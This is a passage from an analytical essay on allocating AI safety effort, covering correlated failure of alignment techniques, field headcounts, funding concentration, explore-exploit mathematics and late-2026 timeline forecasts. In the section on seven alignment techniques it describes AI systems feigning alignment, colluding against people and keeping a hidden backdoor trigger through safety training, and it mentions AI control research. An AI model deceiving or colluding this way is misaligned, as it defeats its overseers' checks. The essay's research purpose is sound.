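for all the approaches that receive anything. V′ is the marginal value, meaning what the last dollar or hour adds. If the last dollar did more in one approach than in another, moving money there would raise the total. An approach should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less than the last dollar elsewhere.

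As an example, suppose value grows with the square root of the number of people, and approach A achieves twice as much as approach B with the same staff. A community of 100 people could divide itself like this:

| People on A | People on B | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |

The best split is 80 to 20. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of people instead, returns would diminish faster and the best split would be about 67 to 33.

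This rule applies to the community as a whole. A donor with $10,000 can hardly change the marginal value of any approach, so that donor should usually give all of it to the approach where the next dollar does the most good.

### Approaches that need a minimum scale

The rule can mislead when an approach achieves nothing below a certain size. Suppose two projects each need 60 people and the community has 100. If it assigns 50 to each, the marginal values are equal because one more person would add nothing to either project, but neither project achieves anything. The community should compare whole allocations here, staff one project fully, and give the other 40 people different work.

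Funders face this problem too. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Lewars admits that this isn't enough to help even one organisation through the later part of its growth, and thinks $50 million to $100 million would be enough.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, has been making much bigger grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That is nearly as much as the $168 million the funder committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in all of 2024. It expects to keep turning down good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

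Large grants also save staff time, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its impact. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers are available to find and vet projects. If staff hours are scarcer than dollars, a funder should divide those hours so that the last hour spent on each option achieves the same amount. One large grant may then be better than fifty small ones, even if the small projects would achieve more per dollar.

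Another funder can still support the small projects if its process is quick enough. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). BlueDot decides on its Rapid Grants in five days on average.

### When one cause defeats several approaches

When several approaches could each prevent a catastrophe and one success is enough, the expected result depends on whether the approaches tend to fail together. In a shared failure, a single cause makes several approaches fail, so they can't serve as backups for one another. Investing is different, because whether two shares fall together affects an investor's risk but not the expected gain.

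Take three approaches that each fail half the time. If they are independent, like the actions in Dickens's breadth-first example, they all fail 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a common cause that defeats all three, and each still fails half the time overall. When the common cause is absent, each must fail with chance (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.29, and the chance that all three fail is

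0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29³ ≈ 0.32.

Adding more approaches of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of approaches | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

Adding a fourth approach that the same cause could defeat would lower the chance of total failure only from 31.6% to 30.5%, while adding an independent one would halve it to 15.8%. The independent approach would be the better addition even if it had only a 4% chance of working.

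Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time are much safer together than one technique that fails 1% of the time, because all ten would fail at once in only one of ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and the single technique is ten times less likely to fail.

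### Seven alignment techniques and what could defeat them

AI companies increasingly rely on what engineers call defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case some of them fail. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind applies it to misuse. Dung and Mai wanted to know how far the layers would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

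| Failure mode | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Cost | Developers won't or can't pay for the technique, for instance by accepting a less capable system |
| Jumps | Capabilities become extreme or leap forward suddenly |
| Deception | Systems tend to pretend to be aligned from early in their training |
| Collusion | AI systems that should check one another work together against people |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways |
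| Hard evaluation | Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it |
| Bad generalisation | Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations |

They then judged which of these would defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Everything except cost and collusion |
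| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI does the rating, using principles that people wrote | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner | Everything except deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty and alter them | Deception and bad generalisation |
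| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost, with jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost and bad generalisation |

By these ratings, 27 of the 49 combinations are failures and three are unclear. The first three techniques, which are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, share five failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same failure modes, so using both covers no more conditions than using one. There is some experimental evidence that techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which several standard techniques together didn't remove a model's hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

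Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the three cheap techniques is very risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only bad generalisation would make both fail. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice, so they recommend much more research on fitting it into standard training. They also favour Scientist AI, but expect private companies to avoid it because it would probably produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future. They therefore suggest a publicly funded project. Because bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, they consider it one of the most urgent research topics in the field.

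The paper's summary table and text disagree on some ratings. The table rates iterated distillation and amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two, and Dung and Mai are wrong that it has among the fewest. The text also counts extreme capabilities as a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table leaves this unclear.

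Counting failure modes also can't show how likely joint failure is, because the ratings contain no probabilities. Six techniques share the risk that alignment training generalises badly, which hardly matters if the chance of that is 1% but could matter more than all the other entries together if it is 40%. Scientist AI has only one definite failure mode in the table, but it is quite likely. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and hope that experiments will replace their judgements.

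They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance. Some of these might still work under conditions where the training techniques fail, so failures could overlap less across the whole field than they do among these seven. People also can't always combine techniques on the same system. Scientist AI needs new training methods and perhaps a new architecture, which makes it more of a backup plan than an extra safeguard for today's models.

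### Where people work

The most detailed headcount of the field comes from Stephen McAleese. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers do technical AI safety research and about 500 do non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Adding up the 2025 lists by category gives:

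| Technical work | Full-time workers | Non-technical work | Full-time workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous | 190 | Governance | 223 |
| Interpretability | 122 | Research | 161 |
| Tests of capabilities and behaviour | 100 | Advocacy | 79 |
| Safety of language models | 82 | Forecasting | 20 |
| Everything else | 110 | Everything else | 6 |

"Everything else" on the technical side includes 11 people working on AI control and 8 working on agent foundations. AI control means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their developers. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act.

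These categories are crude because McAleese put each organisation into only one of them. All 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. Commenters pointed out that this misses academics who don't describe their work as AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups. One put the Center for Human-Compatible AI's technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's 10. Another thought only about a quarter of the 25 people counted at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did relevant work.

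Arb Research's estimates for individual agendas depend heavily on how each agenda is defined. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering models, 5 to 50 on control and about 15 on a programme devoted to neglected approaches, compared with 500 or more on iterative alignment. The reviewers estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at Anthropic and less than 3% at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

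Published papers give a rough idea of how the balance has changed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how rarely AI safety research addresses racial harm, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Between 2020 and 2025, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on robustness, defences, limiting capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% to 60%.

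Agent foundations accounted for between six and eight safety papers at these conferences in both 2020 and 2025. Its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers grew from about 34 to nearly 1,300. Six to eight papers may still be too few, but the drop in share doesn't show that people abandoned the subject.

### Where the money comes from

Projects with quite different theories of change can fail together for non-technical reasons. For example, they can all lose their funding at once if they depend on the same donor.

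The funding platform Manifund lists what 13 funders give to AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the total, $409 million out of $566 million. Its expected share for 2026 is about 54%, $1 billion out of $1.85 billion. The figures are rough because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and because several of the 2026 amounts are targets.

These shares may understate how much depends on one fortune. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, should be the second-largest funder in 2026, with about $250 million. Lewars expects that newly rich people from AI companies could bring in more than $37 billion. The field could therefore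 depend less on one couple and more on the value of a few AI companies.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, provide a "concentrated share" of the field's funding and that other funders can correct their blind spots. It was slow to act on the view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already supporting such research.

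Coefficient Giving also said that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If so, marginal values were far from equal. One reason is that Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Another is that the source of money matters in policy work. A conservative group has more influence if its donors are identifiably conservative, as does a group working on European policy if its donors are European. Many grantees also want only a minority of their money from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving made this estimate while recruiting donors, and the gap may have changed since then because its own giving has grown so much.

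Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's size than one twice as big. Two funders are less likely to overlook the same project, and grantees would be safer if one funder ran into a scandal, as the FTX Foundation did before it collapsed. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars, whose firm would probably benefit if donors spread their money more widely, admits this conflict of interest. Lewars also concedes that new funders would compete for scarce grantmakers, choose worse grants at first and sometimes fund the same thing twice.

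More funders also make it more likely that somebody pays for a harmful project. If each funder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one funder, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks they can avoid most of this risk by comparing notes. They would have to do so quite thoroughly, since even five funders quadruple the risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried something similar, asking a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 grants. But funders who follow one another's opinions too closely will also miss the same good projects.

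### Uncorrelated bets

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to one that fails less often but in the same way as other techniques. The main objection is that this could take too many resources from the best approach and spend them on several poor ones.

Both sides have a point, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 researchers work on one approach and give it a 60% chance of success. If ten of them leave, that chance falls to 58%. Whether they should leave depends on where they go:

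| What the ten researchers do | Chance that at least one approach works |
| --- | --- |
| Stay | 60.0% |
| Join one independent approach and give it a 10% chance | 62.2% |
| Join an approach with the same 10% chance, but with a 30% risk of a common cause that defeats both | 59.7% |
| Spread over ten independent approaches, giving each a 0.2% chance | 58.8% |

Moving the researchers helps only if they go to an independent approach and there are enough of them to make progress on it. In this example, they need to give that approach at least about a 5% chance of success. If the original approach were so crowded that losing ten people lowered its chance by only half a percentage point, just over 1% would be enough.

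Ten people can be enough to open up a line of research. McAleese counted ten at Redwood Research, whose work on control has since spread to the UK AI Security Institute, as Redwood's funder Coefficient Giving points out. Building a new kind of AI system is harder. McAleese also counted ten people at LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, but a system that has to compete with the leading companies' models will surely need far more. Its chance of success also depends on how likely people are to use it.

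## The mathematics of exploring and exploiting

Whether ten researchers should move to a new approach depends on its chance of success, which usually nobody knows until somebody has tried it. Trying it takes time that could have gone into the best known approach. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1930s, mostly in cases where someone chooses between the same options many times and soon sees how each choice turns out. Strategy seldom works like that, but the simple cases show what the right balance between exploring and exploiting depends on.

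### When a search pays for itself

Suppose an organisation has N periods to work and a project that yields 1 unit of value per period. It can spend one period searching for something better. It produces nothing during that period, but has a 0.1 probability of finding an option worth 3 units per period. If the search fails, the organisation goes back to its old project.

Without a search, the total is N. With a search, N − 1 periods remain, each worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 on average, so the expected total is 1.2(N − 1). This is larger than N only if N is greater than 6.

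| Periods available | Total without a search | Expected total with one search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 22.8 |

With 20 periods, the search is a good idea even though nine times out of ten it fails and leaves the organisation with 19 units instead of 20. One time in ten it succeeds, and the total is 57. Anyone who judges searches by their usual result will think most of them were mistakes.

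More generally, if a search has a chance *p* of finding an option worth *v* per period, the search is worthwhile when *p*(*v* − 1)(N − 1) > 1. A 2% chance of an option worth 11 is as good as a 10% chance of an option worth 3, because *p*(*v* − 1) is 0.2 in both cases.

If each further search has an independent 10% chance of finding the better option, the organisation should keep searching until it finds it or has only six periods left. With 20 periods, that allows up to 14 searches. On average it would search for 7.7 periods and end with 34 units, but 23% of the time it would find nothing and end with 6. This assumes later searches are as promising as early ones. If the organisation looks in the best places first, it should give up sooner.

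### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. If U(*a*) is the value of choosing option *a*, then

value of information = E[max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | result)] − max over *a* of E(U(*a*)).

In the example, someone who has to choose without searching takes the known project, worth 1 per period, because the unknown option is worth only 0.3 on average. Someone who can choose after searching gets 1.2 per period on average. The information is therefore worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for each remaining period, but getting it means giving up one period of the known project, worth 1. The 12 percentage points in the earlier example of cooperative development and a moratorium came from the same subtraction.

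Information is worth nothing to a decision if no possible result would change the decision. If the unknown option could yield at most 0.9 per period, there would be no point in finding out exactly how much it yields. So it makes sense to look for cruxes before funding research.

### Bandits and regret

The standard model of exploring and exploiting is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a player picks one of K options in each of T rounds and sees only that option's payoff. Each option has its own fixed distribution of payoffs, which the player doesn't know.

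*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the model to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who was thinking of medical trials, and credits a 1952 paper by Robbins with the idea of regret. Regret is how much less the player expects to earn than someone who knew the best option from the start:

R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ\* is the average payoff of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the option picked in round *t*.

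For the organisation with 20 periods, if there is a better option to find, never searching has a regret of 60 − 20 = 40 and searching once has a regret of 3. If there is nothing to find, never searching has no regret and searching once has a regret of 1. Weighted by the probability of each case, the expected regret is 4 for never searching and 1.2 for searching once. The difference of 2.8 matches the table above.

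A simple strategy is to try every option equally often for a while and then stick with the one that gave the highest average reward. Slivkins shows that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the trial phase should last about T^(2/3) rounds out of T. This is 100 rounds out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million, so exploration takes a smaller share of longer games. A player who instead drops each option once it looks clearly worse than another can limit the growth of regret to about √T, and no method can guarantee much slower growth.

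### The Gittins index

Someone who always picks the option with the best average so far may never find out that another one is better. The statistician John Gittins found a score that avoids this problem. As *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) writes it, the Gittins index of an option is

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

Here rₜ is the payoff in round *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes each round count for less than the one before. The player gives up on the option at time τ, which can depend on the results so far. The top of the fraction is the expected total payoff up to τ, and the bottom is the expected number of rounds, both discounted. The index is therefore the highest average payoff per round the player can get from the option by choosing when to quit.

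This freedom makes an uncertain option worth more than its expected payoff, because the player can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces part of Gittins's table for options with a payoff of either 1 or 0 and a discount factor of 0.75. In the table, an untried option starts with one win and one loss.

| Record so far | Expected payoff | Gittins index | Bonus for what a trial may teach |
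| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untried | 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.121 |
| One success, one failure | 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.076 |
| Two successes, two failures | 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.055 |

All three options have the same expected payoff, but the untried one has the largest bonus because the player knows least about it.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that a player choosing between a sure payoff and an unknown option should experiment as long as the unknown option's index is above the sure payoff. In the running example, the sure payoff is 1 and the index of searching is 0.3*x* / (1 + 0.1*x*), where *x* is γ / (1 − γ) and γ is the discount factor. The organisation should search if γ = 0.9, which gives an index of 1.42, but not if γ = 0.75, which gives 0.69. The break-even value of γ is 5/6. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, gives the rule of thumb that planning for T periods corresponds to a discount factor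 of about 1 − 1/T, so 5/6 corresponds to six periods, the same break-even point as before.

The index can also rank options in a surprising order. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with the Pandora's box problem, in which someone already has an offer worth 10, can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, and keeps only the best thing found.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
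| Contents | 14 half the time, otherwise 0 | 18 a fifth of the time, otherwise 0 |
| Expected gain from opening this box only | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expected result from opening this box first, and the other if it is empty | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Gittins index | 12 | 13 |

Box 1 is better for someone who can open only one box, but someone who can open both should start with Box 2, the long shot. If Box 2 contains 18, there is no need to pay to open Box 1. If it is empty, Box 1 and the offer of 10 are still available. Each box has an index, G, which is the sure amount that would make opening it pointless. For Box 2, (18 − G) / 5 = 1, so G is 13. Looking only one step ahead loses little here (11.3 instead of 11.4), but in other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large.

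This is an argument for a research organisation to try a long shot that takes few resources to test before a safer new idea, provided the safer idea will still be available afterwards.

The index also saves a great deal of calculation. With ten options that can each be in ten states, there are ten billion combinations to plan for, but the player can calculate each option's index separately and needs only a hundred numbers. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain that this works because options don't change while nobody is using them, so the player can always return to one later. Always picking the highest index is only guaranteed to be best when the game goes on forever with a constant discount factor, a condition also stated in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026). The guarantee doesn't hold when there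 is a fixed deadline.

### Upper confidence bounds

The Gittins index requires the player to start with probabilities for how good each option is. A simpler method works without them. The player gives each option the score

UCB(*a*) = average payoff of *a* so far + √(2 ln T / *n*(*a*)),

where *n*(*a*) is how often the player has tried it, and picks the highest score. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an option's true average is very unlikely to be above its score, so the player in effect treats every option as being as good as it could plausibly be.

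Suppose there are 1,000 rounds. The player has tried one option 400 times, with an average of 0.6, and a second option 50 times, with an average of 0.4. Their scores are 0.79 and 0.93, so the player should pick the second option despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.4, the second option's score falls below 0.79 after about 93 trials in total, and the player goes back to the first. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that optimistic methods of this kind approximate Gittins's policy well with far less calculation.

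Nobody will try a theory of change 93 times, but the mathematics still gives a reason not to compare a new idea with an established one on expected results alone, because people also learn from trying the new one. However, optimism about the unknown is safe only if the worst result is a wasted round, as with a slot machine.

### The 37% rule

The secretary problem is a model of search in which the searcher can't go back. An employer who wants to hire the best applicant interviews them in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot, knowing only how they rank against the earlier applicants. With many applicants, the best policy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first one who is better than all of those. If the employer starts by rejecting a fraction *x*, the chance of hiring the best applicant is −*x* ln *x*. This is highest at *x* = 1/e, or about 37%, where the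 chance of success is also about 37%. There is the same chance that the best applicant is among those rejected at the start, in which case the employer is left with whoever comes last.

This rule rarely fits strategy, though people sometimes quote it as advice to spend 37% of their time exploring. A funder who passes over a theory of change can usually come back to it. The second-best theory may be nearly as good as the best, whereas the employer in the problem counts hiring the second-best candidate as a failure. The employer loses nothing by interviewing, while searching for a new strategy takes time away from the current one. People also don't know how many strategies there are to find, so they can't tell when they have seen 37% of them. The rule fits somewhat better when offers expire, for instance when a politician will sponsor a bill only this session.

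### A model in which search takes over half of all effort

A bandit player starts with a list of options, but people working on strategy often have to find their options first. *How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?*, written in 2022 and published about three years later, models this search. It concludes that individuals and communities should spend more than half of their effort looking for new projects. When publishing it, the author noted that they might no longer agree with some of its conclusions.

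The conclusion depends on how much projects differ in value. The author argues that their impact roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project's value X exceeds *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*k* / *x*)^α

for any *x* above a minimum *k*. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, as *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law* points out. In practice this means that the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because sooner or later an even bigger value turns up.

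A simplified calculation shows how this favours search. Suppose a community spends a share *s* of its effort on finding projects, can tell which find is best, and puts everything else into that one. The best of *n* projects is typically worth about *n*^(1/α) times a constant, so the total value is proportional to *s*^(1/α) × (1 − *s*). The best share is

*s* = 1 / (1 + α).

A third of all effort should go to search if α = 2, and half if α = 1. Search should get more than half only if α is below 1, where the mean is infinite. The author approximates the distribution of impact with a Pareto distribution that has an infinite mean, but accepts on one line of argument that the true mean is finite.

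One of the author's reasons for choosing a Pareto distribution comes from technology. If constant yearly spending makes a technology improve exponentially, each doubling takes the same amount of work. This fits a Pareto distribution, where a project that exceeds a given value has the same chance of exceeding twice that value, however high the value is. In a thinner-tailed distribution, each doubling would be harder than the last. The analogy is rather loose, because engineers improve a chip by building on the previous one, whereas a search for new theories of change may have to start from scratch each time.

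The author also estimates how much effort should go into prioritization, the comparison of known projects. If *k* longtermist projects (ones that aim to improve the long-term future) are equally promising and their values are unrelated, evaluating each one is as important as working on the best one, so the community should divide its effort evenly over *k* + 1 tasks. With 25 projects, only about 4% of the effort would go into carrying out the best one. If the projects' values are strongly correlated, comparing them matters less, and the share for direct work rises to something like 1/√*k* or 1/log *k*, which is 20% or 31% for 25 projects.

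Both claims assume that evaluators can identify the project that will turn out best, an assumption the author calls quite unrealistic. Evaluators who look at projects one at a time can also stop once they find one that is good enough, as in the Pandora's box problem, so they may not need to evaluate all 25.

The author gives each claim two probabilities:

| Claim | Chance that it is true | Chance that it is true and the model is mostly right about why |
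| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact across projects has a heavier tail than a log-normal distribution | 70% | 55% |
| Its tail resembles that of a Pareto distribution | 40% | 30% |
| More than half of effort should go to searching for new projects | 45% | 20% |
| With unrelated projects, effort should be split evenly over *k* + 1 tasks | 40% | 25% |
| With strongly correlated projects, direct work should still get only a small share | 40% | 20% |

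So the author thinks the headline claim is more likely false than true, and more than half of the author's belief in it comes from outside the model. The claim is a reason to take search more seriously than most people do, but not a sound basis for setting a budget.

### How the result weakens under a log-normal distribution

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply. Its tail is heavy, but thinner than a Pareto tail. The paper says a log-normal distribution seems only somewhat less likely than a power law such as the Pareto distribution. Its model leaves the log-normal out, which the paper acknowledges exaggerates the importance of search.

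The next table shows by how much. It compares a Pareto distribution with α = 1 to a log-normal distribution chosen so that the best of ten projects is equally good under both. Each entry is a multiple of the median project's value.

| Projects found | Typical best, Pareto | Typical best, log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 72 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 722 | 73 |

Going from 100 projects to 1,000 makes the best one ten times better under the Pareto distribution, but less than three times better under the log-normal one. If the community could find 100 projects by doing nothing but search, the best share of effort to spend on search is about half under the Pareto distribution and 35% under the log-normal one. If it could find 1,000, the Pareto share stays at half and the log-normal share falls to 30%. If projects differ less, so that the best of ten is only 2.7 times as good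 as the median, the log-normal share with 100 projects is about 23%. These figures don't support the claim that search should get more than half of the effort, but they still support a good deal of searching.

We probably can't tell from data which distribution is right. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* (Daniel, 2019) quotes a statistical analysis in which figures for cities, wars, book sales, scientific citations and several other things plausibly fitted a power law, but also fitted a log-normal distribution. The two differ most among the largest values, where there is the least data. SoGive, a group that researches charities, says that nobody knows how heavy the tail of cost-effectiveness is, and that knowing would help people decide how much to explore. *How much does performance differ between people* advises against asking whether something is heavy-tailed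 at all. It is more useful to ask, say, what share of the total comes from the top 1%. That share is about half for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, and 16% for the log-normal distribution in the table.

### What the model leaves out

The author lists several omissions, including diminishing returns, which could push the result either way. Suppose α is 1, so that half of all effort should go to search. If searchers find the obvious projects first, so that the number they find grows only with the square root of their effort, the best share for search falls to a third. If instead the value of work on the chosen project grows with the square root of effort, the best share rises to two thirds, because moving people off that work reduces its value only a little.

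Harm is a more serious omission, since a search for unusual projects will also turn up unusually bad ones. *Counterproductive Altruism* argues that the usual reasons for thinking the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones also suggest that some interventions do orders of magnitude more harm. Search can still be worthwhile, because people who find a terrible idea can decline to pursue it, provided they recognise that it is terrible. In AI safety they may well not, since people in the field still disagree about whether founding some of the leading AI companies helped.

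Projects with a tiny chance of an enormous impact are another difficulty. If α is 1 or less, they can outweigh everything else, and the author admits having no good way to deal with them. The model also counts only the impact a project has through its theory of change, not its side effects, and leaves out what others learn from one person's search.

### Where strategy breaks the assumptions

In the standard bandit problem, the player sees each payoff at once, the payoffs don't change, and a bad choice wastes only one round. In strategy, feedback may take years or never come, payoffs change, some trials can't be undone, and people also learn from ordinary work. The following table compares the effects of these differences by changing one thing about the running example in each row.

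| Change to the example | Searching pays with at least |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7 periods |
| The known project has a 10% chance per period of drying up | 6 periods |
| The discovery has a 10% chance per period of becoming useless | 8 periods |
| The result of the search arrives three periods late | 10 periods |
| The search fails to recognise half of the good options | 12 periods |
| Ordinary work has a 5% chance per period of revealing the better option anyway | 15 periods |
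| The search has a 5% chance of doing damage worth 40 units | 17 periods |
| The discovery has a 20% chance per period of becoming useless | No number is enough |

Only the possibility that the known project will stop producing results favours exploration. Someone whose current strategy may stop working has more reason to look for another, and to keep looking after finding one. For example, backers of the AI safety plan that relies on companies' promises to pause need an alternative if companies start to rewrite those promises.

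Change makes exploration less worthwhile when discoveries don't last. At a 20% chance of failure per period, a discovery lasts five periods on average, and its expected benefit is never quite enough to justify the search, however long the organisation keeps working. A safety technique that works on only one generation of models may be an example. Slivkins describes versions of the bandit problem in which options become unavailable temporarily or permanently, and notes that forms of the upper-confidence-bound method still work well. In those versions, however, players still see their payoffs immediately.

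Slow or missing feedback mostly weakens the case for exploring by trial. Researchers can't try a treaty several times and compare the results, and intermediate signs are easy to misread. But a trial with slow results has to start early to be useful, so people who expect to need the answer have reason to begin now. They also shouldn't stop at the first answer. In a simulation of a charitable funder, Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, found that relying on a single study of each intervention did much worse than choosing carefully when to evaluate it again. Even the best policy Naguib tested fell well short of the ideal.

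Trials that can't be undone call for more caution than any bandit method recommends. A developer that releases a model's weights to find out whether people misuse them can't take the weights back. It makes sense to explore in reversible ways first, for example by testing inside the company or writing the plan out as a scenario. This favours studying options over trying them. But delay can also be irreversible, and if an option is about to disappear, a quick trial may be the only way to learn anything about it.

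Learning by doing reduces the need for separate exploration, because people can discover the better option during their normal work. It also means that a project that teaches more may be the better choice even if its direct value is somewhat lower. For example, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities also provide evidence about how hard alignment is, which helps people decide whether to back the plan that relies on those tests.

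## How deadlines, the maturity of a field and AI labour change the balance

In the running example, a search takes one period and has a 10% chance of tripling what the organisation achieves in each period that follows. With ten periods available, one search raises the expected total from 10 to 10.8. With five, it lowers the total from 5 to 4.8. The only difference between the two cases is the horizon, the time left to use a discovery.

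If the search takes *c* periods, it is worthwhile when 1.2(N − *c*) > N, or N > 6*c*. The horizon therefore has to be more than six times as long as the search, which means more than 18 months for a three-month search and more than six years for a year-long one. The multiple would be smaller if the search were more likely to succeed or success brought a larger gain.

### When nobody knows the deadline

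Suppose there is a 60% chance that the organisation has only three periods and a 40% chance that it has twenty. Searching loses 0.6 units in the short case and gains 2.8 in the long one. The expected gain is 0.76, so the organisation should prefer searching to never searching. In this example the gain rises by 0.2 with each extra period, so only the average horizon matters. That average is 9.8 periods, well above the break-even point of six, although the median is three.

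The average can also mislead when a distribution has a very long tail. Toby Ord argues for such distributions in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026). His own forecast is for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of technological progress. The forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The last decades of that range raise the average a lot, but few strategies found in 2026 will still be useful in 2090. Anyone planning a search should therefore count only the years in which its result would still matter.

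### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

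Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These partly rely on data about the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

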